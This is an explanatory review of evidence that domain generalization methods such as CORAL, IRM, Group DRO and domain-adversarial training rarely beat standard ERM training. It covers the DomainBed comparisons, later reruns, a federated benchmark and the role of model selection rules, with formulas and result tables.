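# Evidence that domain generalization methods rarely beat standard training

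## What domain generalization is and what its methods try to do

Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several sources so that it will work on a source it has never seen. Since 2020, controlled comparisons have mostly found that these methods do only about as well as ordinary training with careful tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that none of thirteen specialized algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average across seven image datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found mostly marginal gains for models that combine video, sound and other signals.

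### Domains and spurious correlations

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. The source domains supply the labeled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work after training. In practice, models often perform much worse on data from a new source. For example, driving systems perform worse in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that work in one hospital may fail in another.

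*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how this happens. Suppose someone collects photographs in two countries to train a neural network to tell cows from camels. In the photographs, 80% of the cows from the first country and 90% from the second stand in green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The network can reach a low error by learning that green means cow and beige means camel, but it would then label a cow on a sandy beach as a camel.

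Here the two countries are the source domains and the beach is the target domain. Accuracy on new photographs from the same two countries is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on the beach photographs is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The link between green and cow is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The training data contain a clue to this, because the link between background and label is stronger in one country than in the other, while cows have the same shape in both. Shuffling the two collections together discards that clue, and much of the research on domain generalization is an attempt to use it.

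### Three settings that differ in the data

Two neighboring problems are easy to confuse with domain generalization. What separates them is the data that the learner has.

| Setting | Data in training | Data at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labeled examples from several source domains | A domain absent from training |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled source examples, plus unlabeled inputs from the target domain | That same target domain |
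| Subpopulation shift | Labeled examples from every subgroup, some of them rare | The same subgroups in different proportions |

In the cow example, unsupervised domain adaptation would give the learner unlabeled beach photographs. Under subpopulation shift, the training set would include a few labeled cows on beaches, and the test set would include many more. These differences matter for the evidence because researchers designed several of the best-known methods for one of these easier settings and only later applied them to domain generalization, where the learner has less information.

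### Standard training

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Suppose there are $N$ source domains, and domain $i$ supplies $n_i$ inputs $x_{ij}$ with labels $y_{ij}$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The average loss of a model $f$ on domain $i$ is then

$$R_i(f)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big),$$

and ERM looks for the model with the lowest average over all the source domains:

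$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i(f).$$

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, which gives each domain equal weight. Averaging over all examples at once is equivalent when the domains are equal in size. Either way, the model is not given the domain each example came from. The usual justification for ERM assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution, which is false by construction in domain generalization.

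Most of the alternatives treat the model as two parts, $f=w\circ\phi$. The featurizer $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a label.

### The specialized objectives

**Group DRO.** Group distributionally robust optimization replaces the average over domains with a maximum:

$$\min_f\ \max_i\ R_i(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the test distribution is some mixture of known groups in the training data. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so a model does at least as well on every mixture as it does on its worst group. They studied subpopulation shift and used prior knowledge of the spurious feature to form the groups. In their Waterbirds dataset, which combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds,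 only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and those images form their own group. The assumption is harder to believe when the groups are whole source domains, because images from a new domain, such as a beach, are not a mixture of images from two pastures.

Another difficulty is that a large network can fit every training example perfectly. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so it minimizes both the average and the maximum loss, and the two objectives no longer differ. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task was to recognize hair color and blond men were rare. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% under both objectives. When they stopped training early, it rose to 88.3% with Group DRO and fell to 25.0% with ERM.

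**CORAL.** Correlation alignment adds a penalty for differences between the features of different domains. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of the features in domain $i$ and $C_i$ for their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Up to scaling constants, the objective is

$$\min_{w,\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_{i<k}\Big(\|\mu_i-\mu_k\|^2+\|C_i-C_k\|_F^2\Big),$$

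where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squared entries of a matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in the 2020 preprint of their study, describe CORAL in this way, as matching both mean and covariance. The original method of Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, matched covariances only, with the loss $\frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$ for $d$ features, and it compared a labeled source $S$ with an unlabeled target $T$. The assumption is that differences in feature statistics between domains are a nuisance with no bearing on the label. The penalty cannot work alone, since a network could satisfy it by mapping every image to a single point. On Office, a benchmark of everyday objects in three image domains, the combined objective raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%, but the learner had the target images, without labels, during training.

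**Domain-adversarial training.** This method tries to match the whole distribution of the features. A second network, the domain classifier $D$, looks at the features and guesses which domain they came from, while the featurizer learns to make the guess fail:

$$\min_{w,\phi}\ \max_{D}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(D,\phi).$$

Here $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the loss of the domain classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses a "gradient reversal layer", which passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the domain classifier to reduce $L_{\text{dom}}$ and the featurizer to increase it. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) argues that the features should carry no information about an input's origin and still allow a low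 error on the labeled source data.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) explicitly states the assumption behind this approach. It assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features may change between domains but the rule that maps features to labels does not. Once the feature distributions match, accuracy on the target should equal accuracy on the source. Matching them requires unlabeled target data, which domain generalization does not have, so its methods can only match the source domains with each other and hope that the target matches too.

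Arjovsky and colleagues object that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. If one country has more cows than the other, features of cows are more common there, and a network that must equalize the distributions has to lose some information about cows.

**Invariant risk minimization.** For this reason invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets the distribution of the features vary and asks for a stable relation between features and label:

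$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \sum_i R_i(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_i(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The features must allow a single classifier to be the best possible in each domain separately. Background color fails this test because a green background is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in the other.

A small example of the authors' makes the difference visible. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ an effect of it:

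$$X_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives weights of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains. ERM therefore puts more than nine tenths of its weight on $X_2$, and its error can grow without limit if something other than $Y$ sets $X_2$ in a new domain. Group DRO has the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimizing the worst domain's loss means minimizing some weighted average of the domain losses, and every such average favors $X_2$ here. Only the rule that ignores $X_2$ satisfies the IRM constraint and still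 predicts well.

The constraint contains a separate optimization for each domain, which makes it impractical for neural networks. The version that people actually run, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i\Big(R_i(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{v\,|\,v=1}R_i(v\cdot f)\big\|^2\Big).$$

The number $v$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the model's output up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, that domain's gradient is not zero and the penalty grows.

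**Mixup and meta-learning.** Inter-domain Mixup applies ERM to blends of two examples from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Meta-learning methods such as MLDG simulate domain shift during training by treating some source domains as unseen and favoring updates that help on both those domains and the remaining ones.

### Why researchers expected these methods to win

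Blanchard and colleagues formulated the problem in 2011 for a medical task, the automatic sorting of cells in flow cytometry data. As Zhu and colleagues recount, the predictor in that work used both the individual input and the distribution of unlabeled inputs from the new domain, so it could adapt to that domain. Most later research moved to computer vision and dropped this feature, so the model had to make a prediction for each image without any information about where the image came from.

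Early theory supported the use of invariant features. In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) proposed an algorithm that makes the input distributions of the domains as similar as possible while preserving the relation between input and label. They showed that greater similarity between domains improves a classifier's expected performance on new ones. Adversarial training and CORAL applied the same idea to deep networks and did well in domain adaptation. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three datasets.

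IRM then came with a demonstration that was hard to ignore. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below five, except that they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads only the shape can reach 75% at best. They also colored the digits so that color agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. ERM scored 17.1% in the test domain, far below the 50% of random guessing, and IRM scored 66.9%. The authors also proved that, in a linear setting with enough sufficiently varied training domains, an invariance that IRM finds there carries over to all domains. (Later proofs concern the conditions under which IRM fails.)

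ERM has to fail on Colored MNIST because color predicts the training labels better than shape does. The example shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary photographs. The IRM paper notes, in a closing dialogue between two imaginary students, that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between pixels and label is often the same everywhere, which gives ERM a good chance of succeeding. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about the benchmarks that became standard, where a single classifier can do well in every domain.

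### Why results before 2020 could not be compared

Results published by 2020 suggested steady progress, but they came from papers that differed in much more than the algorithm. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, the figures that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected rise from an average accuracy of 69.2% for a 2017 method to 84.5% for a 2019 one. Some of the papers used ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, and others used the 50-layer ResNet-50. With plain ERM, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 3.7 points on average, several times the advantage that any specialized method later showed over ERM under equal conditions.

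The datasets varied too. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, where the domains are angles of rotation, every domain contained the same 1,000 digits, so the test digits had already appeared in training at another angle. Tuning was the least clear part. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the penalty strength $\lambda$, and some papers did not explain how these were chosen. Readers could not rule out that the test data had been used to choose them, and a gain from better tuning could easily be mistaken for a gain from a better algorithm.

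### The kinds of evidence since then

Controlled comparisons hold the network, the data and the tuning budget fixed and change only the method. The best known is DomainBed, the testbed of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. These comparisons can show whether a method wins on particular datasets, but seldom why. Explaining why requires diagnostic experiments, in which the researcher constructs the shift and so knows its cause, though this makes the test less realistic. Some researchers measure many models before and after a shift and look for a pattern that holds whatever the training method. Such a pattern is a correlation, and a new method could break it. Experiments on training data keep the algorithm fixed and change what it learns from. Mathematical results can prove that no algorithm could succeed with the domains it has, but only under assumptions that real data may not meet.

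## Controlled comparisons on standard image datasets

Later controlled comparisons followed the design of DomainBed, and several reuse its code. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented thirteen specialized methods and compared them with ERM, training about 58,000 networks on seven image datasets. The design removes most of the inconsistencies that made earlier comparisons unreliable, although some of its details also affect which method performs best.

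### The DomainBed protocol

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between color and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 15,588 | 65 |
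| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, including quick drawings and paintings | 586,575 | 345 |

On PACS, for example, the experimenter hides one domain, say the sketches, and trains on the photos, art and cartoons. The experimenter randomly sets aside 20% of each domain for choosing hyperparameters and leaves 80% for training and final testing. The software then draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trains one network with each. Under training-domain validation, the experimenter keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the set-aside photos, art and cartoons, and that network's accuracy on the sketches is the result. The experimenter repeats this with each of the other domains hidden, and the average of the four results is the method's score on PACS.

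DomainBed then repeats the whole study so that it runs three times in total, with new splits, starting weights and hyperparameters each time. For PACS alone, this means training 240 networks per method. Many earlier papers reported how much results varied between random seeds but ignored variation from the hyperparameter search, so one method could look better than another only because its search happened to draw good values. DomainBed's error bars include this variation. It also searches separately for each method over the settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate. Searching beyond 20 combinations did not improve the results significantly.

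On every dataset except the two MNIST ones, all methods start from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. All methods also use the same data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images through crops, flips, color shifts and the like. ERM makes slight use of the domain labels, because every training batch contains the same number of images from each source domain. *ERM++* (2023) calls this a very weak use of the labels, since it only stops large domains from dominating small ones.

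### The main result

The table gives accuracy in percent under training-domain validation for ERM and eight of the thirteen alternatives. The last column is the average over all seven datasets, including the two MNIST ones.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
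| Mixup | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| **ERM** | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Domain-adversarial | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| MMD | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

SagNet randomizes image style during training so that the network relies on content. MMD is another method that matches feature distributions across domains. The five methods missing from the table averaged between 65.6 and 66.2, so four of the thirteen alternatives scored higher than ERM and nine scored lower. CORAL beat ERM by 0.9 points, but no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level.

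Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of their three model selection rules. But in their tables, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points (65.0 to 63.2) when they chose hyperparameters by leaving out one source domain at a time.

A lack of significance is also only limited evidence that the methods perform equally, because each has only three repetitions. On Terra Incognita, ERM's accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in ERM's average. CORAL's advantage could plausibly be zero or well over a point.

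### What the average hides

Two of the seven datasets hardly separate the methods. On Rotated MNIST every method scored between 97.6 and 98.2, and on Colored MNIST all but one scored between 51.4 and 52.1. Including these two datasets shrinks the differences between the averages in the final column. CORAL beats ERM on each of the other five datasets. Its average over those five is 64.6 and ERM's is 63.3, a lead of 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 over all seven.

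The clearest gains are on OfficeHome, where CORAL beat ERM by 2.2 points and SagNet and Mixup each beat it by 1.6, with standard errors of 0.3 or less. Testing thirteen alternatives on seven datasets gives 91 comparisons with ERM, so a few large gaps would appear by chance. But CORAL also beat ERM on OfficeHome in later reruns, so its gain there is probably real.

DomainNet has the opposite effect on the average, because IRM and Group DRO each trail ERM there by 7 points or more. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 70.6 and ERM 70.9, so IRM's poor overall score comes almost entirely from DomainNet. MMD's 23.4 on DomainNet has a standard error of 9.5 points, so its training probably collapsed in some repetitions.

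Short training may be part of the explanation. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), which follows DomainBed's settings, trains every network for 5,000 steps regardless of dataset size. With the default batch of 32 images per domain, that is about 80 passes over the source images of PACS but only about two over those of DomainNet. A method whose penalty slows learning would be hurt most on DomainNet, and its result there would reflect the training budget as much as the method.

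### Why penalty methods can tie with ERM

CORAL, domain-adversarial training and IRM all turn into ERM as their penalty weight $\lambda$ approaches zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of their alternatives can match ERM for this reason, since some settings make them behave like it. They mention coefficients set to zero, but their published search ranges for these weights stop short of that. For IRM the search draws

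$$\lambda=10^{u},\qquad u\sim\text{Uniform}(-1,5),$$

so $\lambda$ runs from 0.1 to 100,000. One draw in six falls below 1. The chance that a search of 20 includes at least one such draw is $1-(5/6)^{20}$, or about 97%. For domain-adversarial training the range is 0.01 to 100, and half the draws fall below 1.

The rule for choosing among the 20 networks also tends to favor a light penalty, unless the penalty helps on the source domains. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on those domains, and a strong penalty usually lowers that accuracy somewhat. When the chosen network has a light penalty, a tie with ERM is weak evidence of how a strong penalty would have done on the target domain.

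This does not guarantee that IRM will match ERM. If only three or four of IRM's 20 draws have a light penalty, IRM has three or four chances to find a good learning rate and batch size for ERM-like training, while ERM has 20. A score slightly below ERM's could come from this disadvantage rather than from a flaw in the idea of invariance. The disadvantage should be small, because searches beyond 20 draws brought no significant improvement.

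### Earlier published results and the size of the network

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the strongest published competitor for each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Its published accuracy | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | DIVA | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | G2DM | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| PACS | RSC | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | DDAIG | 65.5 | 66.5 |
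| Average | | 81.6 | 81.9 |

ERM beat a composite of four different methods by 0.3 points. On PACS it scored clearly below RSC, which trains a network while repeatedly discarding its most active features, and it also trailed two other published methods. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2 on PACS, 2.6 points below its published figure and slightly below ERM. The drop could be due to looser tuning in the original paper or a weaker implementation in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say explicitly that their result does not refute the earlier work.

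This comparison did not hold the network fixed, and ERM's advantage over published results depends heavily on its larger network. In an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time, switching to ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, while data augmentation raised it by only about 0.5. These averages include the two MNIST datasets, on which nothing changed. Over the other five datasets, the larger network adds about 5.2 points and augmentation about 0.7, compared with 1.3 for CORAL. With ResNet-18 and augmentation, ERM scores only 60.0 on OfficeHome, far below the 65.5 it was reported to surpass.

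The effect of augmentation was small on average, but it too varied widely between datasets. Augmentation raised accuracy by about 5 points on Terra Incognita and lowered it by about 1 point on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that the networks' ImageNet training had already included augmented images, so the experiments may underestimate the benefit. They suspect that how well such a network generalizes to new domains depends mainly on its ImageNet accuracy.

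Changing the architecture can matter even apart from network size. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) used a vision transformer, a different type of image network, in which separate groups of weights handle different parts of an image. Trained with plain ERM, it achieved the best results on seven of eight DomainBed datasets under training-domain validation. Adding specialized objectives to the same network improved its results further, so changes to the architecture and the objective can both help.

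### What a negative result can establish

No experiment can prove in general that a method fails to outperform ERM, because another dataset, network or implementation might reverse the outcome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their claim to their own setting and let readers judge how relevant that setting is. They doubt parts of it themselves, noting that someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as more useful tests.

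They also question whether the task is possible on some of these datasets. If photographs contain too little information about how cartoons look, every method faces the same limit on accuracy, and a tie is no evidence of their relative merits. Nobody knew what that limit was. Each method's success also depends on the problem, because each assumes that some particular relation stays the same across domains, and no one can check this before seeing the target.

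"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends using either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average accuracy. This is more favorable to specialized methods than the study's reputation suggests. The large, steady progress reported in earlier papers disappeared when methods were tested under equal conditions, but this does not show that domain labels are useless.

### Later reruns

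*Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) repeated the comparison with 21 earlier methods on the five datasets other than MNIST, using ResNet-18 and again 20 random settings with three repetitions. ERM averaged 58.1 and CORAL 59.4, the same 1.3-point lead as in the original study on these datasets. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores, had the highest average of the 21, at 59.7.

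The paper also counted wins and losses against ERM on each dataset, ignoring differences within the error bars. Eight methods had more wins than losses, nine had more losses, and four came out even. Fourteen of the 21 beat ERM on PACS, and fifteen lost to it on DomainNet. Only four never did worse than ERM on any dataset: CORAL, SagNet, spectral decoupling and Fish, a method that favors updates on which the source domains agree. The identity of the better methods is therefore fairly stable between the two studies, though their advantage is small. (The paper's own new method came first, at 60.3, but a paper that introduces a method is not a neutral judge of it.)

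*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* reprints results for ResNet-50 with only five settings per search, in which ERM scored 62.8 and CORAL 63.9. In the same table, ERM with weight averaging, which combines the network's weights from many points in training, scored 66.9. *ERM++* also reports gains of over 5% from better-chosen training settings. Changes to ordinary training can therefore improve results more than most changes to the objective.

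The ERM baseline also varies across these reruns. With ResNet-50, ERM scored 85.5 on PACS in DomainBed and 83.1 in the later run. *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024) lists three ERM results on PACS, ranging from 85.2 to 87.1. In that study, the averages of ERM, CORAL and VREx, a relative of IRM, all lie between 86.2 and 86.4. If a new method beats a single quoted ERM score on PACS by one or two points, the difference may only reflect an unlucky ERM run.

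*DomainLab* (2024) provides a check using software other than DomainBed. DomainBed searches for settings separately for each method, whereas DomainLab can draw one pool of settings for all methods, which reduces the role of chance in the search. In a test on PACS with sketches held out from training, ERM was again competitive, and poorly chosen settings made some specialized methods fail to train. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reran the algorithms under a revised protocol because the usual ImageNet training may leak information about the test domains.

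The 2026 reruns cover parts of the suite. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), ERM with ResNet-50 reached 67.1 on OfficeHome and 49.0 on Terra Incognita. The Terra Incognita score is 2.9 points above DomainBed's ERM score, a bigger difference than any specialized method's lead on that dataset in the original table. In the same rerun, IB-ERM, which adds a penalty meant to limit the information in the features, scored 1.3 points higher than ERM on Terra Incognita (50.3) and 1.5 points lower on OfficeHome (65.6).

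*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the objective by freezing the pretrained network and training only what comes after it. In this setup, IRM and VREx showed no consistent improvement over ERM, while the paper's new method gained 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. The advantage disappeared when the whole network was trained. With photos as the hidden domain of PACS, the new method scored 95.0, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. Photos are by far the easiest target in PACS and leave little room for improvement, so this tie is weak evidence about harder domains. Still, it suggests that gains measured on a frozen network may not carry over to the more usual practice of training the whole network.

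### A federated version

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train on their own data and send only model weights to a central server, which averages them. Hospitals could train a shared model this way without exchanging patient images. In *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023) compared 14 methods, including ERM, on seven image and text datasets with 100 clients. They chose models by accuracy on a separate validation domain and varied how they distributed the source domains across clients.

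PACS is the one dataset that this benchmark shares with DomainBed. With all the data in one place, ERM and Fish both scored 94%, and the other methods scored 92% or 93%. With 100 clients, ERM scored 95% or 96% and had the highest average in every arrangement. Group DRO and FedDG, a method designed for federated domain generalization, were within about two points of ERM, a difference inside the error bars. Other methods did much worse. Fish, for example, fell to 65% when each client had an even mix of the domains and to 35% when the domains were mostly separate.

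The federated setting puts methods that compare domains at a disadvantage. When a client has data from only one domain, it has nothing to compare, and the adapted methods reduce to ordinary federated training. ERM loses less because it doesn't rely on such comparisons. Its success here is partly a result of the communication limits, so it does not independently confirm DomainBed's findings.

ERM also scored low in absolute terms. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from 243 training domains, its score fell from 34% with the data in one place to 20% when each client's data were as separate as possible. The 20% was still the best score in that arrangement.

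Bai and colleagues also measured how much there was to gain on each dataset by dividing the performance of ERM trained without target data by that of ERM trained with some. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the ratio was 1. The change of domain did not hurt performance there, so no method could show an advantage by correcting for it. Bai and colleagues recommend testing only on datasets where the ratio is below 1.

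Specialized methods did much better on the benchmark's two subpopulation shifts, where they can work directly on the groups that appear in the test. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, IRM scored 89% and ERM 77% with the data in one place. With an even mix of domains over 100 clients, CORAL scored 81% and ERM 61%. The gap was wider on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where MMD scored 63% and ERM 36% with the same split. Bai and colleagues' table shows CORAL, Group DRO and several other methods well ahead of ERM on CelebA in the federated setting, although they write that only FedDG overtook it.

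## Choosing a model without data from the target domain

Any comparison like DomainBed trains many networks for each method, and the experimenter has to pick one without seeing the target domain. In ordinary machine learning this is easy, because the held-out data resembles the data the network will be used on later. But in domain generalization, a network may score well on held-out data from the source domains and still fail on the target domain.

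Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that model selection is part of the learning problem, and they regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete. A rule for choosing hyperparameters relies on an assumption about how the target domain relates to the source domains, just as the IRM penalty does.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose two checkpoints, or saved states of a network during training, give different labels to some input $x$. One possible target domain contains only $x$ with the first checkpoint's label, and another contains only $x$ with the second checkpoint's label. Each checkpoint is always right in one domain and always wrong in the other. The source data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only source data picks the same checkpoint for both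 domains and is wrong in at least one. Real targets are not this arbitrary, and the proof does not establish how well a rule can do when the target resembles the sources in some regular way.

### Three selection rules

DomainBed applies three rules to the same kind of random search. Suppose again that the dataset is PACS and the sketches are the target.

Training-domain validation chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. It assumes that the target's distribution is similar to the sources'. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, notes that most studies in that neighboring field also use this method, although the validation data may not represent the target.

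Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task. For each combination of hyperparameters, the experimenter trains one network without the photos, one without the art and one without the cartoons, and tests each on the domain it missed. The experimenter then picks the combination with the highest average accuracy and retrains with it on all three domains. This assumes that the domains are like random draws from one larger population of domains, so that accuracy on a held-out source domain, such as photos, is a good guide to accuracy on sketches. It also multiplies the amount of training. *OoD-Bench* (2021) drops the rule partly for this reason, and adds that with only two source domains, leaving one out removes much of the training data.

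When the target domain is sketches, oracle selection keeps the network that does best on held-out sketches. Because it uses labeled target data, it needs no assumptions about the target domain, but it is not a valid test of domain generalization. It is used to estimate how much a better selection rule could improve results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each combination of hyperparameters to be checked on the target data only once, at the end of training. The score can be too high, because the choice uses target data, or too low, because the limit leaves fewer networks to choose from.

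Researchers have suggested other rules, such as tuning on all the domains of a different dataset. *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, uses a rule that combines validation data from the source domains with one query of the target domain per training run. Any rule that queries the target is still a form of oracle selection.

### A worked example: Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST the assumption behind training-domain validation is false by design, because color agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the sources but only 10% in the target. Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. For two equally large source domains, the accuracies in percent are:

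| What the network uses | Source domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 |

Using both cues does not raise the source accuracy above 85%. Even in the domain where color is less reliable, it favors its label by odds of $0.8/0.2=4$, and shape favors its label by odds of only $0.75/0.25=3$. When the two disagree, color is the better guess, so the best combined prediction is simply the color. Training-domain validation would therefore pick the color network even if the search had also produced a perfect shape network. (A few real datasets also show ID and OOD accuracy moving in opposite directions.)

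DomainBed hides each of the three domains in turn. The table gives the accuracy of ERM and IRM for each hidden domain under the three selection rules.

| Color agreement in the hidden domain | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| 80% | 72.9 | 73.3 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
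| 10% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 58.5 |
| **Average** | **51.5** | **52.0** | **36.7** | **40.3** | **57.8** | **67.7** |

ERM's average of 51.5 is close to random guessing because it combines two near-perfect results with a complete failure. When the 90% domain is hidden, color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 10% in the other, so color is almost useless across the two and ERM learns the shape. The same happens when the 80% domain is hidden. ERM fails when the 10% domain is hidden, which is the only case that tests what the dataset was built to test.

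In that domain, whether IRM appears to work depends on the selection rule. Under training-domain validation it scores 10.2, no better than ERM. Under the oracle it scores 58.5, about 30 points above ERM, with a standard error of 3.3. The random search therefore produced IRM networks that relied much less on color, but training-domain validation did not select them. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), the Colored MNIST experiments that made IRM famous used the test environment for model selection. Those experiments showed that the IRM penalty can produce a better network, but gave no way to find it without target data.

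Leave-one-domain-out validation fails in a different way. Suppose the 90% domain is hidden. A network trained on the 80% domain learns that color agrees with the label and scores about 10% when tested on the 10% domain. A network trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. They average 15%, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50% by guessing. This validation method therefore favors settings or checkpoints at which the network has barely learned. ERM's measured scores of 50.0 and 50.1 suggest that this happened.

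### The oracle gap on the other datasets

Colored MNIST is an extreme case. ERM's accuracy on all seven datasets shows how much the rule matters elsewhere:

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 36.7 | 97.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
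| Oracle | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that oracle selection improves ERM's accuracy by 2.3 points, although the averages in their table differ by 2.1. About nine tenths of this gap comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, oracle selection changes ERM's accuracy by less than half a point, so a better selection rule would have helped little there.

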